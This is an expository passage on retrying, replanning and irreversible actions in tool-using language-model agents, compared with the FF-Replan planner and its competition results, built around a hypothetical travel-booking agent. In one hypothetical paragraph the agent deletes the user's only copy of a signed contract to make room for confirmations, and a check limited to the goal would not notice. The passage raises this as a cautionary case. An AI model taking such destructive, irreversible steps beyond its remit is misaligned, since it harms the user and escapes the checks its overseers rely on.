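# Retrying and replanning in tool-using language-model agents, compared with the FF-Replan planner

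## Plans, uncertain actions and the agent loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and reads the result of each one before choosing the next. Automated planning is an older branch of artificial intelligence whose programs, called planners, work out sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Actions can fail in both fields, and a common response is to act as though the next step will succeed and choose again if it does not. FF-Replan, the planner that won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, worked this way, and many language-model agents do much the same.

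Suppose that Ana, in Lisbon, asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel room for a conference in Vienna. She needs to arrive by Monday evening and spend no more than €600. The agent can call web tools that search for flights, book seats and rooms, send email and manage the files in Ana's online folder. Commercial agents already do part of this. According to Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a ChatGPT agent can search for and book flights, though the user takes over for payment.

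### States, goals and plans

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) uses a standard form in which a state is a set of facts and anything outside the set counts as false. At the start, "the airline has a seat for sale" is in the set and "Ana has a seat" is not. The goal is a condition that a state can meet, in this case that Ana has both a seat and a room. An action has a precondition, which must hold beforehand, a list of facts it makes true, and a list of facts it makes false.

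A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. Ana's plan might be to search for flights, book the €240 flight, and then book a €300 room. The plan has no conditional steps, so it works only if each action has the result that later steps depend on. That result is the action's assumed outcome.

Real booking sites are less reliable. Suppose the airline's site accepts a booking request 80% of the time and otherwise returns a temporary error and changes nothing. The request is then a stochastic action, meaning that it can have more than one outcome, each with some probability. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) represents such an action as a precondition and a finite set of outcomes, each with its own probability and its own two lists of facts. The probabilities add up to 1.

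A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model made up of states, actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, t) that taking a in s leads to state t. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached s. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) uses a goal-directed variant that adds a starting state, a set of goal states and a cost for each action.

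The solution to an MDP is a policy, which assigns an action to each state. Ana's plan doesn't include an action for when the hotel sells out, but a policy would. The difficulty is that there can be a very large number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million possible states, and Pineda and Zilberstein note that the number can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the problem's description.

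One way to judge a policy is by its probability of reaching the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues give this value, V, as 1 in a goal state and 0 in a state where the attempt has ended without success. In any other state it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

V(s) = Σ P(s, a, t) · V(t), where a is the action the policy assigns to s and the sum runs over the next states t.

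If the agent's policy is to send the booking request until the site accepts it, and the seat is the only goal, then V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V, because a failed request leaves Ana exactly where she was. Solving this gives V = 1. If the chance of success stays at 80% and requests carry no penalty, the agent is certain to get the seat eventually, after 1.25 requests on average.

### Determinization

Determinization turns a problem with uncertain outcomes into one where every action has a single, certain outcome. Röger and Keller (2018), in *Planning and Optimization F5. Determinization*, distinguish two main forms. Single-outcome determinization keeps only one outcome of each action, usually the most likely. All-outcomes determinization turns each outcome into a separate action. The table shows both forms applied to the booking request and to a second action, joining the waiting list for a full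 flight.

| | Request a seat | Join the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 80%: Ana has a seat; 20%: error, nothing changes | 30%: Ana has a seat; 70%: nothing changes |
| Likeliest outcome only | Ana always gets a seat | Ana never gets a seat |
| One action per outcome | "Request and get a seat"; "request and get an error" | "Join and get a seat"; "join and get nothing" |

For the booking request, the choice of form hardly matters, because a planner has no use for an action that only produces an error and so ends up with the same plan either way. The choice does matter for the waiting list. If every flight is full and the list is Ana's only remaining option, the likeliest-outcome version of the problem has no solution. Keller and Eyerich (2011) describe this risk of single-outcome determinization, which may make a solvable task unsolvable. Keeping every outcome avoids that,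 but it lets the planner pick "join and get a seat" as if it could control the outcome. Röger and Keller call this form "utterly optimistic". The number of actions can also become unwieldy. If one call can independently succeed or fail at booking a flight, a room and a transfer, it has eight outcomes and so becomes eight actions; with n such parts, it becomes 2 to the power n actions.

Neither version contains the 30%. In exchange, planning is faster. Röger and Keller point out that a determinization is often solvable in practice when the MDP is not. A planner can also correct for errors in the simplified problem by alternating between planning and acting, which they call the plan-execute-monitor cycle. It chooses an action for the current state, executes it, observes the new state and plans again from there until it reaches the goal. This avoids wasting effort on states that never come up,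 but more thought before the first action might have prevented a poor decision.

### The agent loop

The agent loop is the cycle in which a language model chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, along with a list of the available tools. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns its final answer, a message without a tool call.

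Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for agents built on its Claude models. In its example, a model asked to fix failing tests runs them and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. ReAct, an early and influential method for interleaving a model's written reasoning with its actions, also follows this cycle.

In Ana's case, the first call might return a list of fares, and the second, a booking request, might return a temporary error. The model then produces its third call from a prompt that includes the error text. This process doesn't require an explicit plan or probabilities, but the agent can still assume outcomes. For example, an agent that buys a non-refundable flight before looking at hotels assumes that an affordable room will be available.

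The loop also differs from the planner's cycle in the feedback it gets after an action. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) explain in *FF-Replan* that the competition server sent each planner an updated state after every action, whereas an agent gets only the tool's output. If a booking request times out, that output may not show whether Ana has a seat.

### Retry, replanning and reset

"Trying again" can mean retrying, replanning or resetting, and the differences matter once actions have consequences. A retry repeats the same action or tool call, such as resending an identical booking request after the site returns an error. Replanning means making a new plan from the state the agent has actually reached. If someone else has bought the last seat to Vienna, the agent might look for a flight to Bratislava and a train from there. A reset returns the environment to its starting state before a new attempt.

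Whether retrying or replanning can help depends on the failure. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates transient failures, which a simple retry solves, from permanent ones, which require another route or, if none exists, stopping. Repeatedly requesting a seat on a sold-out flight, for example, is useless. But if a failed action has left the state unchanged, a planner that replans from that state may well choose the same action, which looks just like a retry from outside. A language model has slightly more information in that situation, because its prompt now includes the error message.

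Resets are easy in a simulation but rare elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues report that planners in the 2004 competition had up to thirty trials at each problem. One domain in the 2006 competition included an action that reset any state to the initial one. Airlines offer Ana no such action. An agent can clear its conversation and start again, but the bookings it has made and the emails it has sent remain. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part.

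The literature uses these terms loosely. *DART* (2026) calls rerunning a whole task "retry-only", though that is closer to a reset. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, but the plugin also adds guidance asking the model to reflect, so the repeated call may differ. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes more precisely between agents' responses to an error, with separate labels for repeating the exact action, repeating it with changed parameters, switching to another tool and abandoning the approach. Only the exact repetition is a retry in the sense used here, so an agent that asks for the Sunday flight after failing to get the Monday one has slightly changed its plan.

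Some systems combine retrying with replanning. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint but keeps notes on what went wrong. In one run, the agent was trying to read a spreadsheet with software that its environment lacked, and at one point it repeated a command and got the same result. The failed commands had left no damage to repair. Going back helped because it ended the fruitless attempts, and the agent then took an approach that did not need the missing software.

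### Recoverable failures, dead ends and irreversible actions

A failure is recoverable if the agent can still reach the goal afterward. The temporary booking error is recoverable, and so is a sold-out flight when another flight fits the budget. A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions can reach the goal. In the terms of Steinmetz and colleagues, it is a state where even the best policy has V = 0.

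In a variant of Ana's problem, the booking request still succeeds 80% of the time, but when it fails, the site charges her €240 for a non-refundable seat on Tuesday. That leaves her €360, which is too little for a Monday flight and a room, at €540 together. The best policy now has V = 0.8 instead of V = 1. The likeliest-outcome determinization is the same for both problems because it drops the 20% outcome in each. The all-outcomes determinization includes an action that buys the Tuesday seat, but no plan that reaches the goal would use it. Both determinizations therefore give the same plan for both problems, which is to request the seat and carry on, even though a second request can fix a failure only in the original.

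Some planning research counts more states as dead ends. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) calls a state a dead end if the problem has no solution from it, and in that branch of planning a solution must keep the goal reachable after every possible outcome. By that standard, Ana is at a dead end before the agent acts, even though she has an 80% chance of success, and all-outcomes determinization can miss this. Steinmetz and colleagues' definition suits agents better because almost no task on the open web is guaranteed to succeed.

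An irreversible action is one whose effect cannot be undone, whether or not it blocks the agent's goal. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the previous state on its own. Its examples include sending an email and deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They distinguish restoration from compensation, which leaves some difference behind. Cancelling Ana's room for a refund is compensation because, although she gets her money back, the hotel may already have turned away another guest, and the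 room may cost more tomorrow.

Dead ends and irreversible actions often occur together, as with the Tuesday seat, but neither implies the other. Suppose Ana has capped the agent at twenty turns, a limit that Anthropic's software lets developers set, and the agent uses all twenty comparing fares. That run can no longer reach the goal, but Ana has lost only some time and the price of running the model, and she can start the agent again. Steinmetz and colleagues model such limits by making the remaining budget part of the state, so that a state with an overspent budget is lost. *Revisable by Design* leaves spent time and computation out of the state because they play no role in deciding what to roll back. Both choices are reasonable, since the first is for judging whether the task can still succeed and the second is for working out what there is to repair.

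The reverse case is more troubling because it can look like success. Ana's online folder is full, so the agent deletes some old files, including the only copy of a signed contract, to make room for the booking confirmations. The flight and room are booked and the confirmations are saved, so the agent has done everything Ana asked. A check limited to the seat and room will find no failure, and so no reason to retry or replan.

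FF-Replan's record suggests that whether a planner can assume an action will work, and choose again if it does not, depends largely on whether it can recover from failures. For language-model agents, there is also the question of what happens when a wrong step leaves the goal within reach but does damage that no later step can repair.

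## FF-Replan in the planning competitions of 2004 and 2006

FF-Replan won the 2004 competition with a method so simple that its developers called it a strawman. Yoon and colleagues published the first technical description in 2007 and said they hoped it would help other researchers beat the planner. They also reported its score on each problem from 2004 and its success rate in each domain from 2006, which show where replanning worked and where it did not.

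### How FF-Replan chooses actions

FF-Replan leaves the planning to FF, an existing planner for problems without chance. FF, described in Hoffmann and Nebel's *The FF Planning System* (2001), searches forward from the current state, using an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. It gets the estimate by solving a simplified problem, in which actions never make a fact false, and counting the actions in the solution. In the simplified version of Ana's problem, she would still have her €240 after buying the flight. The estimate is quick to compute, and FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition.

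FF-Replan adds a determinization and a table that pairs states with actions. The table starts empty, and the program then works as follows:

1. Before the first action, determinize the problem, and record which original action each deterministic action came from.
2. Look up the current state in the table. If it has an entry, go to step 4.
3. If it has no entry, call FF to make a plan from the current state. Work out which states the plan will pass through if every action has its assumed outcome, and store each of them with the action that the plan takes there.
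4. Carry out the action stored for the current state.
5. Observe the new state. Stop if it meets the goal, and otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose FF's plan for Ana's agent is to request a seat and then book a room. The table now has two entries, one for the state in which Ana has neither and one for the state in which she has only the seat. If the airline's site returns a temporary error, Ana still has neither, so the program finds the first entry again and retries the request without calling FF. If someone else buys the last seat, the new state has no entry, and FF has to make a new plan, perhaps through Bratislava. The program therefore replans only when an unexpected outcome produces a state that the table doesn't cover.

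The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. Yoon and colleagues later switched to all-outcomes determinization because the first version's performance depended heavily on which outcome it kept. They ran the newer version on the 2004 problems after the competition, so those scores are not official results. With every outcome available, FF-Replan takes an action only if it begins a plan that could reach the goal. The planner therefore stops acting once it reaches a dead end, but it does nothing to avoid dead ends.

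### The 2004 competition

Younes, Littman and colleagues designed and ran the competition, which they describe in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005). Ten planners from seven research groups entered, and each faced twenty previously unseen problems. The competition server drew the outcome of each action at random. Planners had 15 minutes for the 30 trials of each problem, and unfinished trials scored zero.

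Fourteen of the twenty problems were variants of Blocksworld and Boxworld. In Blocksworld, the planner builds towers of blocks, and each time it picks up or puts down a block, there is a 25% chance that the block falls onto the table. In Boxworld, trucks and planes deliver boxes to cities, and a truck ends up in the wrong city 20% of the time. The planner can recover from either failure by picking up the block again or driving the truck on from wherever it is. The intended outcome is also the most likely one, so single-outcome determinization keeps it.

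The single-outcome version solved twelve of the fourteen problems in all 30 trials. It never solved the Blocksworld problems with 15 and 18 blocks, although it solved the one with 21 blocks every time. Yoon and colleagues found that it failed mainly because FF took too long to plan. The all-outcomes version solved all fourteen problems in every trial, even though it gave FF more actions to consider. Their best explanation is that FF can plan to use some failures as shortcuts. For example, moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, but a failed pick-up puts it there in one.

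Results varied more on the other six problems. The table shows how many of the 30 trials each version completed and how many the best possible policy would complete on average, according to the analysis by Younes and colleagues.

| Problem | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tireworld, with roadside assistance | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
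| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Tireworld, without assistance | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Zeno Travel, which Yoon and colleagues list as "ztravel", involves flying passengers between cities. To represent actions that take an unpredictable amount of time, the organizers split each one into a "start" action and a "complete" action. The action that completes boarding succeeds with probability 1/20, and the one that completes disembarking succeeds with probability 1/30. Otherwise nothing changes, and the planner can try again without penalty. Because the most likely outcome of each of these "complete" actions is that nothing happens, no passenger can ever board in a model that keeps only that outcome. FF therefore found no plan, and the single-outcome version failed every trial. Ana's waiting list causes the same problem.

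The all-outcomes version keeps the successful outcome and plans as if boarding will work the first time. When boarding fails, the state is unchanged, so the planner takes the same action from its table and tries again, needing about 20 attempts on average. It completed all 30 trials this way. Nothing in Zeno Travel is hard to recover from, so the single-outcome version's score of zero came entirely from its choice of determinization.

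In Tireworld, the planner drives a car to a destination, and each step carries a 15% chance of a flat tire. Without roadside assistance, a flat is a dead end unless the car is carrying a spare. The best policy takes a longer route to collect spares and succeeds about 57% of the time. A planner that assumes no flats has no reason to collect spares, so it takes the shortest route, which has nine steps. Younes and colleagues calculate that it will arrive with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. That predicts about seven successes in 30 trials, and both versions of FF-Replan achieved seven.

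One rival is listed with 30 successes on this problem, but Younes and colleagues traced that score to a server bug that let planners carry out actions that should have been unavailable. A fairer comparison is with mGPT, the overall runner-up, which succeeded 16 times.

When roadside assistance was available, a planner could always recover from a flat tire, and FF-Replan reached the destination every time. But each call for assistance deducted as many points as reaching the destination earned. Younes and colleagues calculate that a planner that took the short route and called for help after every flat would lose 29 points per trial on average, whereas one that gave up at the first flat would gain about 22.

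Towers of Hanoise is a puzzle in which the planner moves a stack of disks between pegs, one or two at a time, and any dropped disk is permanently lost. Moving two disks at once saves steps but is riskier until the largest disk has moved. A planner that always moves two would succeed 37% of the time, compared with 62% for the best policy. The all-outcomes version's 11 successes match the 37% rate. It is harder to explain why the single-outcome version never succeeded, because success is the most likely outcome of every move.

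In exploding Blocksworld, each block can explode once, with probability 0.3 each time the planner puts it down, and the explosion destroys whatever is underneath. A common first step in Blocksworld is to unstack every block onto the table. Putting down seven blocks this way has a 92% chance of destroying the table, which makes the goal unreachable. The best policy sets off dangerous blocks on top of blocks it doesn't need, and it succeeds 49% of the time. FF-Replan did far worse, but no other planner succeeded at all. Yoon and colleagues write that only the all-outcomes version had any successes, but their results table lists three successes for the single-outcome version.

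Fileworld has no dead ends, and the likely problem there was time. The planner has to sort 30 files into five folders, and it learns which folder a file belongs in only after it asks. The folder a plan assumes is wrong four times out of five, and a wrong guess can mean another call to FF. The single-outcome version's 14 successful trials averaged 60 seconds each, and the all-outcomes version's 29 averaged 29 seconds each. Each version therefore spent about 14 minutes on its successful trials, just under the limit.

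FF-Replan won the competition overall but did much worse on these six problems, where the planner that had benefited from the bug came first. Younes and colleagues attribute the overall win mainly to the large share of ordinary planning problems with some noise added. They had designed some of the other problems specifically to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty, and another planner might well have won if there had been more of those.

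### The 2006 competition

The 2006 competition was larger than the one in 2004. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists nine domains with 15 problems each and 30 trials per problem, or 4,050 trials in total. Four planners entered, and the winner, FPG, succeeded in 54.29% of the trials. Robert Givan, who helped develop FF-Replan, was one of the two organizers. FF-Replan was not an official entrant, but Yoon and colleagues tested both versions of it on the same problems.

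| Domain | Dead ends? | All-outcomes | Single-outcome | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenoworld | No | 100% | 7% | 27% (FPG) |
| Random | No | 100% | 73% | 65% (FPG) |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 100% (FOALP) |
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 77% | 100% (FOALP) |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 69% | 91% (Paragraph) |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 0% | 56% (FPG) |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 0% | 23% (FPG) |
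| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% (FPG) |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 0% | 54% (FPG) |

The all-outcomes version succeeded in about 77% of trials on average across the nine domains, well ahead of FPG. The single-outcome version, which won in 2004, averaged about 41%, so it would have come second in 2006. Zenoworld accounts for part of the gap, since it is similar to Zeno Travel.

The all-outcomes version averaged 95% in the four domains without dead ends and 62% in the other five. In Elevators, the goal can remain reachable even after a large failure. The planner collects coins around a building, and Jiménez, Coles and Smith explain in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner* that it can fall down an elevator shaft while moving along a floor. It then ends up on another floor and can continue from there. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's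 scores below 100% in Elevators and Blocksworld to the time FF needed on the larger problems, a problem made worse because FF-Replan starts each new plan from scratch.

In 2006, FF-Replan scored higher in domains with dead ends than the 2004 results would suggest, partly because some of the problems were easier. In the 2006 version of exploding Blocksworld, losing the table no longer made the goal immediately unreachable, and planning around explosions mattered much less. Many of the Tireworld problems did not require a careful choice of route. On those that did, Yoon and colleagues say that FF-Replan seems to have avoided flats by luck. Its successful trips averaged only 2.7 actions, so there were few chances for a flat.

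FF-Replan also faced weak rivals in some domains. In Pitchcatch, it failed almost half its trials but still had the highest success rate, because three of the four official entrants never succeeded. Yoon and colleagues think that FF-Replan's main advantage in such domains was that it could handle larger problems than planners that work with the full MDP. Rivals that could handle both the problem size and the risk of dead ends did better, as Paragraph did in Tireworld. FF-Replan's first places in these domains are therefore poor evidence that replanning can deal with dead ends.

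Success rates also don't measure how many actions a planner takes to reach the goal. In Blocksworld, FF-Replan's successful trials averaged 73 actions with all-outcomes determinization and 44 with single-outcome determinization, compared with 37 for FOALP, which solved every problem. Jiménez and colleagues attribute extra steps of this kind to fragile plans that fail more often and so need more repairs. The 2006 version of Blocksworld let planners move a whole tower at once, with a lower chance of success than moving a single block. All-outcomes determinization ignores that difference, so FF would tend to choose the tower move because it shortens the plan. This may explain much of the gap.

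Röger and Keller (2018), in *Planning and Optimization*, note that FF-Replan's results led researchers to question whether the competition problems were "probabilistically interesting", a term that later work defined precisely. They also note that the winner of every probabilistic track up to 2018 used some form of determinization.

### Why replanning works without dead ends

There is a simple argument for why replanning should succeed when a problem has no dead ends. Suppose that from every state, the planner can find a plan of at most N steps, and that each action in a plan has its assumed outcome with probability at least p. The probability that a whole plan runs without a surprise is then at least p multiplied by itself N times, or pᴺ. If there is a surprise, the planner makes a new plan from the state it has reached. The new plan has at least the same chance, because in an MDP the probabilities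 depend only on the current state and not on earlier bad luck. The probability that k plans in a row all fail is therefore at most

(1 − pᴺ)ᵏ

This gets closer and closer to 0 as k grows, so the planner eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

If Ana's agent needs two bookings and each request succeeds 80% of the time, a plan has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of working without a failed request. The chance that five plans in a row fail is at most 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%.

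For longer plans, the bound can be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every surprise undoes all progress. With p = 0.75 and N = 20, it allows for an average of 315 plans. But a slip in the 2004 Blocksworld problems only leaves one block on the table. At the slip rate that Younes and colleagues give, moving a block from the table to the top of a tower takes an average of 3.1 actions instead of two.

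An unexpected outcome can lead to a state that is already in FF-Replan's table from an earlier plan. The program then follows the stored action instead of making a new plan. From any state in the table, the stored actions still lead to the goal if each has its assumed outcome. They may come from several plans, so the route can be longer than any one of them, but it can't have more steps than the problem has states. So the argument still holds with a larger N.

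It matters that FF-Replan sticks to a plan until something unexpected happens. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) points out that a program that replans after every action may never reach the goal, even if every action works. For example, an agent might put a flight in Ana's shopping basket, replan and decide on the train, empty the basket, and then replan and decide on the flight again. One remedy in that paper is to require each new plan to have fewer actions than the last. FF-Replan avoids this particular loop because it stores the whole plan.

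The argument also assumes that the planner always finds a plan. As Zeno Travel illustrates, this can fail even when there are no dead ends, because the determinization may have removed every route to the goal. If the determinization keeps all outcomes, a plan exists wherever the goal is reachable, but FF still has to find it. Hoffmann and Nebel gave FF a slower, complete search for when its main search fails. FF-Replan can also fail when a goal can be met in several ways, because it picks one arbitrarily before it plans. If Ana would accept any of three hotels and the program picks one that is full, FF will find no plan even though the other two have rooms.

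The planner must also know which state it is in, as it always did in the competitions. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) shows that a planner without this knowledge must avoid "belief dead ends", even if the goal is reachable from every state. In a belief dead end, nothing the planner can do will ever let it establish that the goal holds. Ana's agent would be in one if its booking request timed out and the airline offered no way to check whether she had a seat.

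Finally, a success probability of 1 guarantees success only with unlimited time. The 15-minute limit was enough for hundreds of failed boardings in Zeno Travel, because each retry needed only a table lookup, but apparently not for all the replanning in Fileworld. Even without a deadline, replanning can waste effort that planning ahead would save. *POrTAL* (2025) describes a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on a kitchen table along the way. The best plan is to check the table while passing. FF-Replan would generally send the robot straight to the desk and, if the cup wasn't there, back to the kitchen.

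## Planning problems built so that replanning fails

FF-Replan's results left open whether a planner ever needs probabilities. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to identify the problems in which it does, which they called "probabilistically interesting". They built small examples in which a planner that ignores probabilities takes a risk it could have avoided.

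### Routes, choices and avoidable dead ends

A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), restates their formal conditions in plain language. A problem is probabilistically interesting if it has:

1. more than one route from the starting state to the goal;
2. a state where the routes part, and where the planner's choice of action affects which one it ends up on;
3. a dead end that is avoidable, but not trivially so. At some state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end, and both could still lead to the goal.

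If there is only one route to the goal, or if luck alone decides which route the planner takes, every planner that finds a route does equally well. Without dead ends, a replanner can retry as many times as it needs. The words "not trivially" exclude actions that can only end badly. No plan that reaches the goal contains such an action, so even the most optimistic planner never chooses it.

In the version of Ana's problem where a failed request buys a non-refundable Tuesday seat, her agent has only one airline to book with. Every planner faces the same 20% risk, so FF-Replan does as well as any. The problem would become probabilistically interesting if a second airline charged the same fare and never sold the wrong seat, but made customers place a hold before paying. Booking with the second airline would take two actions instead of one, so FF-Replan would choose the first and run a 20% risk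 of buying the wrong seat.

Some determinizations of such a problem lead to the right choice, by luck or by design, as in Little and Thiébaux's best-known example. It is therefore too strong to claim, as the blog post does, that a planner that determinizes such a problem will do worse than one that uses the probabilities.

### The climber

A man is stuck on a roof because his ladder has fallen. He can climb down without it, which takes one action but has a 40% chance of killing him. Or he can call for help and climb down safely once someone raises the ladder, which takes two actions. The goal is to be on the ground and alive, so climbing down without the ladder has V = 0.6 and calling for help has V = 1.

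Little and Thiébaux compared three ways of determinizing the problem: likeliest-outcome determinization and two forms of all-outcomes determinization with different action costs. In one form, each action costs 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest. In the other, an outcome with probability p costs −ln p, which is 0 for a certain outcome and rises as the outcome becomes less likely.

| Determinization | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling for help and using the ladder | Planner's choice | Chance of survival |
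|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest outcome only | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costing 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costing −ln p | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help | 100% |

Replanning doesn't improve the 60%, because no plan leads to the goal after a fall.

The choice in the first row depends on the size of the risk. In a version of the problem on the 2008 planning competition's website, Thiébaux and Little describe the odds in a comment as "50-50", but the code gives the fall a probability of 0.4. At 40%, a safe landing is the most likely outcome, so the planner's model leaves out the fall. At 60%, the fall would be the most likely outcome, so climbing alone would look useless and the planner would call for help. At exactly 50%, the result depends on how the program breaks ties. This kind of planner is therefore most dangerous when a risk is serious but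 has a probability below 50%.

The costs in the last row work because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the outcomes in a plan have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the plan's total cost is

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … = −ln(p₁ × p₂ × …)

The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one most likely to run exactly as written. In the climber problem, it is also the plan most likely to reach the goal, because the only possible unplanned outcome is the climber's death.

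In other problems the two can differ, because the planner penalizes a harmless surprise as much as a fatal one. Suppose one booking site returns a temporary error half the time, and another accepts 90% of requests but otherwise sells Ana the Tuesday seat. Retrying on the first site is certain to work eventually, but the planner gives a successful request there a penalty of 0.69, compared with 0.11 on the second site. It therefore chooses the second site and takes an avoidable 10% risk.

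The costs are also misleading when an action can succeed in several ways. A service that puts Ana in one of four suitable hotels, each with probability 25%, always gets her a room. But the planner treats each of the four outcomes as a separate action costing 1.39, so it chooses to ask a single hotel that accepts only 30% of requests, at a cost of 1.20.

### Triangle tireworld

Little and Thiébaux's triangle tireworld poses the same kind of choice, which gets harder as the problems get larger. It resembles the 2004 competition's Tireworld without roadside assistance, but the roads form a triangle. The shortest route runs along one side, where there are no spare tires. The safest route goes the long way around the triangle and has a spare at every stop, so a car that takes it is certain to arrive.

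*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) tested two single-outcome determinizations on ten of these problems, with 50 trials of each. One assumed that the car never gets a flat and the other that it always does. The table compares the first four results with the number of successes expected on the direct route if the car has a 60% chance of avoiding a flat at each stop. A flat at the destination doesn't matter, so only the stops in between count.

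| Problem | Stops without a spare on the direct route | Expected successes on that route | Successes when assuming no flats | Successes when always assuming a flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 10.8 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 4 | 50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.4 | 0 | 50 |

Pineda and Zilberstein give 60% in one place as the chance of a flat and in another as the chance of avoiding one. The close match suggests that the second is correct and that the optimistic planner drove straight to the goal every time, arriving when it didn't get a flat. The planner never succeeded on any of the six larger problems.

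The pessimistic planner assumes a flat tire at every stop, so it can only find plans that go through places with spares. The assumption is false 60% of the time, but the error is harmless because the car then has access to a spare it doesn't need. This planner succeeded in every trial of the first nine problems and in 28 trials of the tenth, where it ran out of time.

Weighting outcomes by −ln p does not help here. In the smallest problem, the direct route takes two moves and the safe route takes four. Each move without a flat adds 0.51, so the direct route totals 1.02 and the safe route 2.04. The safe route scores worse because it has more chances for a flat, and the weights don't account for the spares that make those flats harmless.

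Assuming the worst outcome doesn't always work either. In Zeno Travel, it would leave the planner with no way to board a passenger. Pineda and Zilberstein conclude that there is no rule of thumb for choosing which outcome to keep.

A replanner can avoid this failure entirely by luck. In the 2008 competition's version of triangle tireworld, the chance of a flat is exactly 50%, so the likeliest-outcome rule ends in a tie. Pineda and Zilberstein's own implementation of single-outcome FF-Replan succeeded in every trial of all ten problems because it happened to break the tie in favor of the flat tire. The all-outcomes version, which is usually stronger, got rapidly worse as the problems grew.

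### What retries are worth near a dead end

The climber has only one chance to get down alone. Many real actions are less stark, since a failure may do no harm or may end the attempt for good. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, fails harmlessly with probability q and is fatal with probability d, where p + q + d = 1. Let W be the probability of eventually completing the step if the agent retries after every harmless failure. The agent either succeeds at once or, with probability q, is back where it started:

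W = p + qW

Rearranging gives W = p/(1 − q), and since 1 − q = p + d,

W = p/(p + d)

Harmless failures take time but don't affect the result, which depends only on whether success or disaster comes first. If d = 0, W is 1 for any p above zero, as expected for a problem without dead ends.

With p = 0.70, q = 0.25 and d = 0.05, W is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.933, compared with 0.70 without retries. That may be good enough for a single step, but a task with 20 such steps succeeds with probability 0.933²⁰, or about 0.25. The same calculation applies to a language-model agent that makes a series of risky tool calls.

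If the agent can make at most k attempts at each step, the formula becomes p(1 − qᵏ)/(1 − q). The table shows the chance of completing all 20 steps for the example above and for a version where the 5% of fatal failures are harmless.

| Attempts allowed at each step | 5% of attempts fatal | No attempts fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 100% |

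With a single attempt, it makes no difference whether some failures are fatal, because any failure ends the task. More retries keep raising the completion rate when no failure is fatal, but when some are, three attempts provide most of the benefit and no number of retries raises the rate above 25%. To complete the task 90% of the time with p still at 0.70, the agent would have to reduce d from 5% to about 0.4%.

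W depends only on the ratio of d to p, so when retries carry no penalty, an action that usually fails can be the better choice. Suppose each step has a cautious alternative that succeeds 30% of the time, does nothing 69% of the time and is fatal 1% of the time. It needs an average of 3.2 attempts per step instead of 1.3, but W rises to 0.968, and the chance of completing 20 steps roughly doubles to 52%.

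The planner would not reliably find this alternative with any of the climber problem's three determinizations. When only the most likely outcome of each action is kept, the cautious action does nothing, so the planner never chooses it. When all outcomes are kept at equal cost, both actions appear to succeed in one step, and the planner chooses between them arbitrarily. When outcomes cost −ln p, the risky action has the lower cost, at 0.36 against 1.20.

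Without a cautious alternative, no planner could succeed more than 25% of the time, and FF-Replan would achieve that rate. A low success rate near dead ends therefore does not by itself show that replanning is at fault. Little and Thiébaux's conditions require another way to act, with a different risk.

### Looking ahead by simulation

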